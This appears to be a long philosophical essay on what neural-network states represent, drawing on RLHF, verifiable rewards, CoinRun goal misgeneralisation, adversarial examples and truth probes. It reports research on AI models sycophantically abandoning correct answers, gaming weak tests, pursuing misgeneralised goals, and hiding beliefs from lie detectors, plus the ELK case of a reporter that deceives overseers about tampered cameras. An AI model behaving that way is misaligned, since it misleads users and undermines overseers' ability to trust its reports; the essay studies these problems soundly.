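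Predicting text accurately can require predicting false statements when people are commonly mistaken. Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles, but many people assume the opposite because Nevada is east of California. Suppose that 70 per cent of the sentences in a training text that compare the two cities place Reno to the east. If nothing else distinguishes these sentences, a model minimizes its expected loss by giving "east" a probability of 0.7. A model that always gave "west" a high probability would match the geography but have a higher loss. As with the annotators who labelled every husky on snow a wolf, the writers' mistakes become part of what the model is trained to predict.

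The same text might also contain airport coordinates and surveyors' reports, which place Reno correctly. To predict these as well, a model could keep one state for where Reno is and another for what kind of writer produced the passage. The first state would carry information about the land, and training would have kept it because it helped predict the surveyors' sentences. It could then be about Reno's real position under Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions. Shea's preference for the most direct explanation favours treating the state as about where the surveyors said Reno was, because that explains the model's low loss more directly than Reno's real position does.

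This doubt would be weaker if a model's success depended on Reno's actual position even when every writer was wrong about it, but next-token prediction includes no such task. Board games avoid this doubt only because the moves in a legal game depend on the actual board, whatever the players believe.

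## What do rewards and human ratings make a network's states about?

Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further by scoring whole answers. Someone who asks such a model whether Reno is east or west of Los Angeles wants to know where Reno is, not what most people write about it. If the score depends on Reno's position, this later training could favour states that carry information about the city itself. But developers can't compute the score directly from the city, so they have to use a person's opinion of the answer or the result of an automatic check.

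### From ranked answers to a reward

Training on human ratings, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually follows a round of practice on example instructions and responses. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes the steps:

1. Raters compare answers to the same question and choose the better one, using criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy.
2. The developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict these choices.
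3. They train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, while keeping it reasonably close to its earlier behaviour.

The reward model gives each answer a number r. In the standard version, its loss for a pair of answers is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose four in five raters wrongly believe that Reno is east of Los Angeles, and so prefer the answer "east" to "west". The expected loss is lowest when σ(d) is 0.8, so the score for "east" exceeds the score for "west" by d = log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The reward model has learned how often raters prefer each answer, and Reno's real position had no effect on it.

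In the last step, the developers subtract a penalty of strength β for departing from the earlier model. The best possible result is then

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

If the model used to answer "west" nine times as often as "east" and β is 0.5, the difference in reward multiplies the odds of "east" by e^(1.39/0.5), or about 16. The odds of "east" become 16 to 9, so the model now answers "east" 64 per cent of the time. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, but its ideal result is the same.

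### The argument from fine-tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless argue that this training can make a model's states about the world. An answer meets the criterion of factual accuracy only if it matches the facts. Training on ratings makes accurate answers more likely, so it keeps the internal states that help produce them. A state that carries information about Reno's position helps because that information makes answers more accurate. The state therefore meets both of their conditions, since it carries information about the city and training selected it for doing so. They add that helpfulness and harmlessness also involve the world, since whether an answer helps or harms someone depends on more than its wording.

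Grindrod objected that training on human ratings, a "relatively marginal procedure", could hardly determine whether a model's states are about anything, when prediction accounts for most of what these models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's abilities are a separate matter from whether its states have content, because many simple animals have states with content and a complex system might have none. Like other defenders of historical theories, they accept that a model that reached exactly the same weights by coincidence, without any ratings, would lack the content that the ratings supplied.

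More seriously, the argument covers only subjects on which raters emphasised accuracy. If none of the rated answers concerned Nevada, the network's state for Reno's position may be unchanged since text-prediction training. The ratings may have selected a general disposition to answer from reliable information, which would extend to Reno, but they might instead have selected a disposition to sound well informed.

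### Approval and accuracy

Raters may try to reward accuracy, but the training program receives only their choices. Shea's preference for the most direct explanation therefore suggests that the model's states track approval, because accuracy leads to reward only through approval. A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters usually approve accurate answers because they are accurate, so accuracy still explains why training kept the states. This reply works well if raters make only scattered mistakes, but less well if they regularly favour something other than accuracy.

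Rewards and human ratings might, for example, favour agreement. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, that differed only in their instructions. The table shows how often three of these versions agreed with users' stated opinions in one test, and how often they answered factual questions correctly in another, where a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer.

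| Instructions | Agreement with stated opinions | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first, even over accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or received its feedback on emails they had written. They found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and satisfying than every other version, and less trustworthy than the one without special instructions. The final emails did not differ detectably in quality.

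Training with these ratings as rewards would move the model away from its most accurate version. Yet the versions told to agree scored no higher than the one without instructions, so approval does not simply increase with agreement. People were also rating respect, trust and satisfaction, not the truth of particular claims. Raters with time to check facts might do better, and the argument from fine-tuning is most plausible for them. Naveed and Fain cite earlier evidence, though, that people choosing between answers can favour the one that agrees even when it is no more truthful.

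Whether ratings cause sycophancy is a separate question. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. It measured how far a suggestion moved a model separately from how firmly the model held its answer. Firmness was the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the suggested one. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 it is 2.1, and with 0.98 and 0.01 it is 4.6. A suggestion that lowers firmness by 3 makes the suggested answer the more probable one in the first case but not in the second. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore give a suggestion as much weight as one that often does.

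Models trained only to predict text already deferred to claims placed before a question, and they deferred more to a professor than to a source described as unreliable. That may be a reasonable use of evidence. But these models usually kept their answers when a user merely objected. Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than the text-prediction model it came from. When the objection named an alternative, most of them gave up confident answers about as often as uncertain ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence should change its answer less often when it is more certain.

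Two of the versions that gave way had learned from example responses but not yet from ratings, so ratings can't be the only cause. All the models were also much smaller than today's leading systems. Not every change of answer is sycophantic. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes an evaluation that counts any departure from a model's first answer as sycophancy, although changing a low-confidence answer may be reasonable.

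The model's output may also follow approval while its internal states still follow the facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports research that traced sycophantic answers to late layers, where the model overrides facts it has learned. An earlier state could then be right about Reno even though the answer is wrong. This would suggest that ratings had not made the earlier state about approval. But it would also be harder to argue that the ratings gave that state its function, because raters would have approved answers that the late layers produced by overriding it.

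### Two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a problem where two very different networks fit the raters' answers. In their example, a network predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions, and a planning program uses those predictions to choose actions whose results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine whatever had happened. The predicting network's states might carry information about the tampering, so developers could train another network, called a reporter, to read those states and answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault.

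People supply the training answers for situations they can understand. One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers according to what the predictor's states indicate about the diamond. Another, the human simulator, works out what the cameras will show and answers as a person watching the video would. In simple situations the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. But if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

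Training on harder cases can favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If the people who answered 1,000 training questions were fooled on 10 of them, the simulator matches all 1,000 answers and the translator only 990, so the simulator has the lower loss. More careful checking would reduce mistakes, but a simulator could also imitate a more careful person.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for example by being more sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations compatible with the video. Its answers would then vary, but not with what had happened to the diamond. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) likewise say that the difficulty of making a system honest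 lies in questions about parts of the environment hidden from the person asking.

The two reporters could have the same training data and loss function, but they work differently. On Shea's account, the direct translator's states would be about the diamond, because their correlation with the diamond explains its correct answers. The simulator succeeds because its states correlate with what a person would believe. So there may well be a fact about what a reporter's answers are about, but finding it would require examining how the network works, because the ratings fit both reporters.

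### Answers that a program can check

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used rewards that don't depend on anyone's approval. DeepSeek's R1 model made the approach widely known that January. A model makes several attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches a stored one and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the program runs the model's code on a set of tests. In a simple version of one common method, training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so training strengthens each success in proportion to 0.75 and weakens each failure in proportion to 0.25. Developers commonly combine such checks with ratings, since no program can reliably judge whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

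Flattery gets no reward under these rules. But a model gets the full reward even if it reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, and the stored answer is a label that could be wrong. Tests of code can also miss errors. Suppose a program must identify leap years, and the tests cover 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that counts every year divisible by four passes them all but is wrong about 1900. Unless the tests include a year like 1900, the reward does not distinguish leap years from years divisible by four.

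Running code gives a result that doesn't depend on what writers or raters believe the code will do, and the Reno example had no such result. If a state helps a model write working code because it carries information about what the code will do, there is a good case that the state is about more than text.

Formal proofs tie reward to correctness more closely, because a sound proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A model can earn a reward only with a valid proof, although someone may have translated the theorem into formal language incorrectly. It is less clear what the model's states would be about. Numbers don't cause anything, so a causal theory like Neander's has no obvious way to explain how a state could represent them.

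In their 2026 post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a robot body is not enough to connect a language model with the world. They say a model that passes commands to a separate robot controller gains no new content merely because the controller moves the robot. They are more optimistic about systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the robot's bodily states and records of movement. In such a system, training can keep a network state because it helps the robot bring about a particular result.

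The strength of this argument depends on what the training measures. If the robot learns to copy recorded movements, the loss measures agreement with the recording. The position of a cup matters only because it influenced the recorded movement, much as reflectance influenced an instrument's labels. If the robot gets a reward for lifting the cup, a wrong estimate of the cup's position leaves the gripper empty, whatever anyone believes. This case is much closer to the toad's, which goes hungry if it snaps at the wrong place. However, something still has to detect success. If a camera does so, a gripper that blocks the camera's view of the cup might earn the same reward as one that holds it. A weight sensor in the table would prevent this, but it might reward the robot for knocking the cup to the floor.

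### A coin at the end of the level

Even when a reward depends on exactly what the developers intended, it can leave open what a network's states are about. In CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which provides the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

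*CoinRun* (2023) describes a later agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. An agent can run into the coin by accident, as the baseline agent did in 55.50 per cent of levels. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and continued past it, so the small difference may be due to its greater skill at avoiding hazards.

An agent's behaviour depends both on its goal and on how it represents its surroundings. One could therefore say that the agent was looking for the coin and wrongly represented it as being at the right-hand end, or that it was trying to reach the end and represented the end correctly. Langosco and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what its developers rewarded.

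Millikan's theory suggests that the agent was wrong about where the coin was. The states that sent it to the right were useful in training only because the coin was there, so they might mean "coin this way". The kimu's state meant "fewer predators this way" for the same reason. On Neander's theory, the agent's states represent whatever feature of the level they had the function of responding to, such as the wall at the end, and they were probably correct.

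Other tests make it doubtful that the agent represented where the coin was at all. The agent had an actor, which chose its movements, and a critic, which estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference. When the end wall was permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The actor seems to have learned only to move right, which requires no state that represents the position of the coin or the end of the level.

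The critic is a better candidate for misrepresentation, because it was trained to predict future reward. In a test level with no coin by the wall, it still predicted high reward there, and none followed. The prediction could be correct as an average over levels like those in training, but then it was never about the level on the screen. Even if the critic was wrong about the reward, it may not have had a state that was wrong about the coin.

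The reward can't settle the matter, because the coin was always at the end of the level during training. A reward for reaching the end would have had the same values at the same times, and so would have changed the weights in the same way. A defender of etiological functions can reply that touching the coin caused the reward and being near the wall did not. That would give the agent's behaviour the function of reaching coins, which it failed to perform in the test levels. But it would not follow that any of the agent's states had the function of responding to coins. Neander similarly denies that the toad's T5.2 cells have the function of responding to nutritional value.

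When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. If an agent that ignores the coin still finds it in 55.5 per cent of such levels, it would miss the reward in only about 0.9 per cent of all training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins in every part of it. Responding to coins in places where it had never encountered one is a form of constancy, and a much better reason to think that the agent's states represented the coin's location.

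Variety in training helps only if it separates the right features. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The relevant state was correct if it meant "yellow thing" and incorrect if it meant "diagonal line". The reward supports neither meaning more strongly, because the rewarded object had always been both yellow and a diagonal line.

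In another game, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. If one of its states represented keys it could pick up, that state misrepresented the pictures, much as the frog on Millikan's theory misrepresents a pellet as food. If the state represented only key-shaped patches on the screen, it was correct. The reward gives some support to the first interpretation, because going to a picture of a key had never helped the agent open a chest.

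## How can a network's error be told from its being right about something else?

Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on correctly labelled photographs of huskies and wolves. Snow covers the ground in 95 per cent of the wolf photographs but only 5 per cent of the husky photographs. A network that responds only to snow will match 95 per cent of the labels. When it outputs "wolf" for a husky on snow, the hidden state behind that output is wrong if it represents a wolf but right if it represents snow. In the second case, the network's only fault is that it uses snow as a sign of wolves.

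Engineers call such a cue a shortcut. Shortcuts raise the disjunction problem, as the frog's pellet does. On Neander's theory, the network's state means "snow" because it responded to snow, but on Millikan's theory it could mean "wolf" because using it succeeded only when there was a wolf. The exceptions in the dataset at least show that the labels were for wolves and not for snow. If every wolf had stood on snow and every husky on bare ground, labels for wolves would have been identical to labels for snow, just as the rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level were identical in CoinRun.

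Experimenters can sometimes control the training data to find out which cue a network has come to follow. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, who trained language models only on text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other. A phrase like "the keys are" fits two rules, that a verb agrees with its subject and that it agrees with the nearest noun. The rules conflict after "The keys to the cabinet", where the subject rule gives "are" and the nearest-noun rule gives "is". The models made the verb agree with the subject in new sentences with many words between the two.

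Nothing in the training text favoured that rule over the other, so the preference must have come from the networks' design or the way they learn. Suppose one of the models had instead followed the nearest noun and continued with "is". English speakers would call this a mistake, but the training text fit the nearest-noun rule equally well. To show that the model was wrong, we would need a further argument, because the experiment shows only how networks handle unfamiliar sentences.

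### Features that people cannot see

People can name both things the state might represent in the case of snow and wolves, but some features that networks use have no name. Researchers found them through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered or designed to make a network give a wrong answer. In a famous case, researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for people to notice, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

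Buckner (2020) recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that when networks gave wrong answers to images made to fool them, many researchers blamed noise, meaning accidental details of the training photographs that the network had fitted. But an image made to fool one network often fools others with different designs and training data, and they often give the same wrong answer.

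Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019. They trained new networks entirely on adversarial images whose labels looked wrong to people, such as an obvious photograph of a dog labeled "cat". The new networks still classified ordinary photographs well, so the alterations to the dog photographs must have contained patterns that people cannot see but that also accompany cats in ordinary photographs. When they instead removed such patterns from the training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. According to Buckner, research groups that doubted these findings ended up replicating and extending them.

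The labels in this experiment looked as wrong to people as the random labels that Zhang and colleagues used, but networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing on new photographs. People therefore cannot tell by looking whether a set of labels corresponds to anything in the images. Similarly, the classifier may have classified the altered panda as a gibbon because the image contained a pattern that reliably accompanies gibbons. If its state represented that pattern, the state was correct.

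Buckner considers two views of such patterns. They might be real features that only an "alien" kind of perception can detect. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and may see striking contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Or the patterns might be artifacts, like lens flares in photographs. A flare gives useful information about where a light source is, so it is not noise. But its appearance depends on the lens as much as on the light, and the flare is not in the scene itself.

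What counts as an artifact also depends on people's purposes. For example, the director J. J. Abrams wanted lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film. But a viewer who mistook one for a phaser beam would still have misread the scene.

Buckner uses a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why usefulness doesn't settle the matter. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue", yet people expect emeralds to stay green. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that evolution made people notice the similarities that had helped their ancestors. Networks have no such ancestry, so the groupings that training produces may match no human concept. Any list of descriptions that researchers draw up for a hidden state might then lack the correct one, and they could call a state wrong about gibbons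 when it was right about something they have no word for. Schulte's proposal to choose the most natural candidate content would be hard to apply here, since people's sense of what is natural may be a poor guide.

Buckner suggests ways to identify artifacts. A feature that many different types of network detect is less likely to be a by-product of one design. Researchers can also test whether changing a feature changes anything else. Buckner used to get migraine auras on a cycle route through one forest, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but treating the aura would not have changed the forest.

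Suppose such tests showed that the pattern comes from a fine detail of gibbon fur. The altered panda photograph contains the pattern but no gibbon fur, so the state is wrong if it represents the fur and right if it represents the pattern. The tests would show that the feature is real, but they would not solve the distality problem of which one the state represents.

Another experiment suggests a more modest content for the networks' states, namely how things look. Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people adversarial images, many of which looked like nonsense, and asked them which label a computer would choose. For most of the images, people picked the computer's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that the networks model how similar things look to people but cannot distinguish what something looks like from what it is. Buckner points out that nobody had trained the networks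 to make this distinction. If their states represent only how things look, many of the classifications that are notorious as mistakes were correct.

### Reading a state and correcting it

Claims that a network has misrepresented something are easy to make and harder to test. Jacqueline Harding set out to make them testable in 2023. One of the toy examples of Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, concerns BERT, a language model that engineers have trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. To evaluate this, Harding divides the network at a hidden layer. The earlier part turns the sentence into a hidden state, and the later part turns that state into a verdict. She proposes three criteria for saying that the states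 represent a property such as part of speech:

- the states carry information about the property;
- the network uses that information to perform its task; and
- a state can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a particular input.

On Harding's account, a state is incorrect if it leads the later part of the network to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks. This usually, but not always, makes the network do worse at its task. The state may be incorrect because the earlier part malfunctioned, or because it worked normally on an unusual input. Harding notes that followers of Neander's theory would usually deny that the second case is misrepresentation.

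A probe can test the first criterion but not the third, because correlations alone do not distinguish a wrong state from a state with a broader meaning. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, illustrates this with a network whose "horse" state sometimes occurs when the image shows a cow at night. To a researcher who looks only at correlations, the state will seem to have two meanings, even if it means "horse" and is sometimes wrong.

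Millière and Buckner describe how to go further, using the example of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. A probe can show that a model's hidden states carry this information. If researchers erase the information and the model produces fewer correct verbs, this shows that the model uses it. Finally, the researchers examine the model's mistakes. Suppose it continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe reads "plural" from the state, the researchers change the state until the probe reads "singular", changing as little else as possible. If the model now produces "is", they have some evidence that the state was wrong about the subject and that this caused the wrong verb. If the probe had read "singular" before any change, the error would more likely have arisen in a later layer.

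In the simplest version, the probe's reading is the dot product of the hidden state h with a direction d of length 1, and a positive reading means "plural". To change the reading to a new value t, the researchers calculate

h′ = h + (t − h·d) × d

If h is (1, 0.5) and d is (0.6, 0.8), the reading h · d is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Setting t to −1 gives h′ = (−0.2, −1.1), which has a reading of −1. Anything the network encodes at right angles to d stays the same. But if the network encodes something else partly along d, such as how many cabinets there are, the correction changes that too, and that side effect may be what changed the verb.

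Even if the correction works perfectly, there is another explanation. The noun nearest to the verb, "cabinets", is plural. If the state represents that noun's number, "plural" was correct, and the fault lay in using that noun to choose the verb. The probe would still read "plural", and changing the state to "singular" would still produce "is". Testing many sentences can show whether the state usually matches the number of the subject or of the nearest noun. But if it matches the subject in most sentences and the nearest noun in some, someone has to decide whether the exceptions are errors or part of what the state represents.

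For this reason, Millière and Buckner insist that the tests need a prior theory of content. Without one, researchers cannot distinguish a state that could be wrong from one that is only a causal step between input and output. A theory based on selection can supply a standard of correctness for ordinary text, where verbs usually agree with their subjects even when another noun comes between them. A state that tracked the subject would have lowered the loss more than one that tracked the nearest noun, so on this theory its function is to track the subject. The argument would not work for the restricted text that Ahuja and colleagues used, because both kinds of state would have predicted its verbs equally well.

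The same applies to snow and wolves. If researchers found the state that responds to snow and switched it off, the network might correctly output "husky". This would show that the state caused the wrong answer, but a state that was right about snow would have caused it too.

Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of error should be one of the tests for representation. Millière and Buckner report David Chalmers's view that it is a condition on a good theory of content, not a principle for finding out what a state represents. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to Harding's on information and use but omits misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The agreement example partly supports this, because a state can have the right value and a later layer can still use it incorrectly, so that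 the model produces the wrong verb. But an engineer repairing the model needs to know whether the error is in the state or the later layer, and the correction test helps determine this.

### The labels used to train a probe

Probes learn from labels too, so they can also pick up shortcuts. Suppose a researcher wants to find the state that represents whether a sentence is true. She collects sentences, labels them "true" or "false", and trains a probe to predict the labels from a language model's hidden states. If the true sentences share some other feature that the false ones lack, the probe may detect that feature instead, and she may call it "truth".

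Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2024 that this is a real danger. They tested popular probes of this kind on negated versions of the statements the probes were trained on. According to Millière and Buckner, the probes did worse than chance.

A probe can do worse than guessing on negated statements if, for example, it detects only whether "Canberra" and "capital of Australia" belong together. It then gives the same answer for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", so it must be wrong about one of them. If such a probe classifies 90 per cent of the original statements correctly, it will classify only 10 per cent of their negations correctly, whereas guessing would get about half right. Millière and Buckner suggest that the actual probes had learned some superficial feature, such as being a simple positive sentence of the sort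 found on Wikipedia.

Without the negations, the researcher might have concluded that the model represented truth and had a false belief whenever the probe's reading was wrong. She would have used the same labels both to name the state and to judge whether it was correct. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore proposed four requirements for a belief-like state: it should track the truth, be logically consistent, be readable by the same method across subjects, and guide what the model says. The negation test checks consistency, since a state that represents truth should change when a "not" reverses what a sentence claims.

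Later work on lie detection has found similar problems. In a dataset used by *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered incorrectly on a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. This definition doesn't require guessing what the model believes. But every lie follows an instruction to deceive, so a probe could learn to detect traces of the instruction rather than the lie. The researchers therefore also test their probes on other types of lie.

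Role-play makes it harder to say what a truth probe should detect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the comparison was between correct and incorrect answers from the same character. If a probe reads "true" while a model playing a flat-earther writes that the Earth is flat, the state it detects might be wrong about the Earth, or it might be right about what the character believes.

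Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to establish independently what models believed. He used 13 models trained to hide their beliefs, and verified those beliefs from the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Probes that had worked on models told to lie did much worse on these. A method that judged the written reasoning remained fairly accurate, at 82 per cent when lies and honest answers counted equally. Cooney points out that this is partly because he selected beliefs that showed up in written reasoning, so his way of establishing what the models believed favoured this method.

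Von Klinski and colleagues recommend training probes on data in which truth is no longer correlated with other features. This would help in the same way as placing the coin at random in some CoinRun levels. But such data can only rule out alternatives that someone has thought of, and the patterns Ilyas and colleagues studied went unnoticed for years.

### Errors that a system can correct

Perhaps how a system responds to its own errors can settle what its states represent. A commenter on the forum dialogue about horses and cows argued that a state is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions. If a system confidently predicts that a flashlight will reveal a horse, and the light reveals a cow, the system was wrong. But if it gave a brown coat and a black-and-white one equal chances of appearing, "horse or cow at night" may be an accurate description of its state.

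Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, proposes that a state represents whatever property it would probably come to indicate better if the system's own error correction revised it in the present environment. On theories based on evolution or training, what a state represents depends instead on its past. In Buckner's example, his three-year-old daughter saw her first tiger and called it a "big kitty". She would probably learn to distinguish tigers from cats, so Buckner says that her state already meant "cat" and was wrong about the tiger.

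A small calculation shows how such a revision can happen without labels. Suppose a system predicts whether an animal will meow from two features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

prediction = w₁ × whiskers + w₂ × large size

After experience with cats alone, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0. The first tiger has both features, so the system predicts 1, but no meow follows. The same kind of update as in the one-weight network, with a step size of 0.1, changes the weights to 0.9 and −0.1, so the prediction for the next tiger is 0.8. As the system meets more cats and tigers, the weights approach 1 and −1, which give 1 for cats and 0 for tigers. The error at each step comes from comparing the expected sound with what the system hears.

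Buckner leaves supervised training out of his theory because whoever supplies the labels already knows the right answers. Fodor rejected appeals to the teacher for much the same reason. By this reasoning, corrections based on users' ratings would not count either. Buckner's theory includes self-supervised prediction because the next input supplies the correction.

Buckner argues that a single revision can be mistaken, in reply to the worry that any change the system made would be correct by definition. A bad revision leads to more failed predictions and further changes, so the system tends to settle on revisions that reduce its errors. He accepts that the outcome may sometimes be unclear. A child's state might be as likely to end up tracking tigers as cats, or might split into two. Its content could then be unsettled at age three and settled at age five.

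The theory makes content depend on what the environment will reveal. If the system never met a tiger or anything else that resembled a cat, it would have no failed predictions to learn from, and it is unclear why its state should mean "cat" rather than "whiskered animal". Buckner also expects a system with limited capacity to merge features that predict the same things. If engineers put one learning network where wolves often leave the snow and an identical one where they never do, the "wolf" states could differ in content from the first day. This would resemble the difference between Fred and Twin Fred, except that it would come from what the networks were likely to learn rather than from their pasts.

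### Frozen weights and learning in use

Buckner's treatment of frogs suggests how his theory would apply to a network whose weights stay fixed in use. A frog that will always snap at pellets, whatever happens afterwards, cannot revise its state to track flies better, so he denies that the state has forward-looking content. The state may have simpler content that comes from evolution, such as "small, dark, moving speck". He also says that if a system cannot improve even when it gets strong evidence of error, its states represent no more than its best discriminations support.

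A frozen classifier will label the altered panda photograph a gibbon every time it processes the image. On this theory, its state seems to represent at most the pattern it can detect, and to be right about the photograph. Many of the errors that people attribute to deployed networks would likewise no longer count as errors, only as mismatches with what users wanted.

Buckner bases content on the system's own abilities. The definition's phrase "if it is revised at all" could be taken to ask what would happen if training resumed, but then the developers would be doing the correcting, with data and an objective of their choice. Different choices could also revise the same state in different directions.

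Another difficulty arises when training ends. While a language model learns to predict text, the model and its training program together detect and correct errors, so they may well qualify as a system with forward-looking content. When the developers stop the program, this content apparently vanishes, even though the weights stay the same. Historical theories avoid that result because a frozen network keeps its history. But Buckner's theory has less trouble with a file of weights that matches a trained network by chance, because the network's states could have content without any history if it could go on learning.

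Even with fixed weights, a language model can change its answers within a conversation. If it writes a program that fails and the error message is added to its input, its hidden states on the next attempt will differ and the new program may work. This resembles error correction, but it lasts only as long as the message stays in the input. The model may also change a correct answer because a user objects, as Yao and colleagues found, so a changed answer is not enough to show error correction. The case for forward-looking content would be stronger if the changes reliably led towards working programs and away from bad advice.

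The theory applies most naturally to a network that keeps learning from its own predictions, such as one in a moving robot that continually predicts what its camera will record next. If the robot mistook an altered picture of a panda for a live gibbon, its predictions would fail when it moved to one side and saw a flat sheet of paper. If it tended to revise its state after such failures, that would be a reason to say that the state was about gibbons and had been wrong. However, prediction errors don't always single out one property, because different ways of dividing up a scene can predict images equally well, as the example of gloss and relief showed.

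Buckner's theory also suggests an experiment for systems that learn, which he illustrates with ravens. Ravens hide food differently when a rival is watching, but they could be responding to the direction of the rival's gaze rather than to the fact that it can see. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner taught ravens to steal food by looking through a peephole. When the ravens later hid food next to an open peephole and heard a recording of another raven, they behaved as if they were being watched, although they could see no rival and so had no gaze to respond to. Buckner takes this as evidence that their states had represented seeing all along, though some remain unconvinced.

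Engineers could do something similar with a learning network that relies on snow to identify wolves. They could show it huskies on snow, followed by evidence that distinguishes them from wolves, such as how they behave around people. If its "wolf" state came to respond to wolves on bare ground and not to huskies on snow, Buckner's theory would count the earlier responses to huskies as errors. If the state kept responding to snow however many predictions failed, those earlier responses would have been right about the snow.
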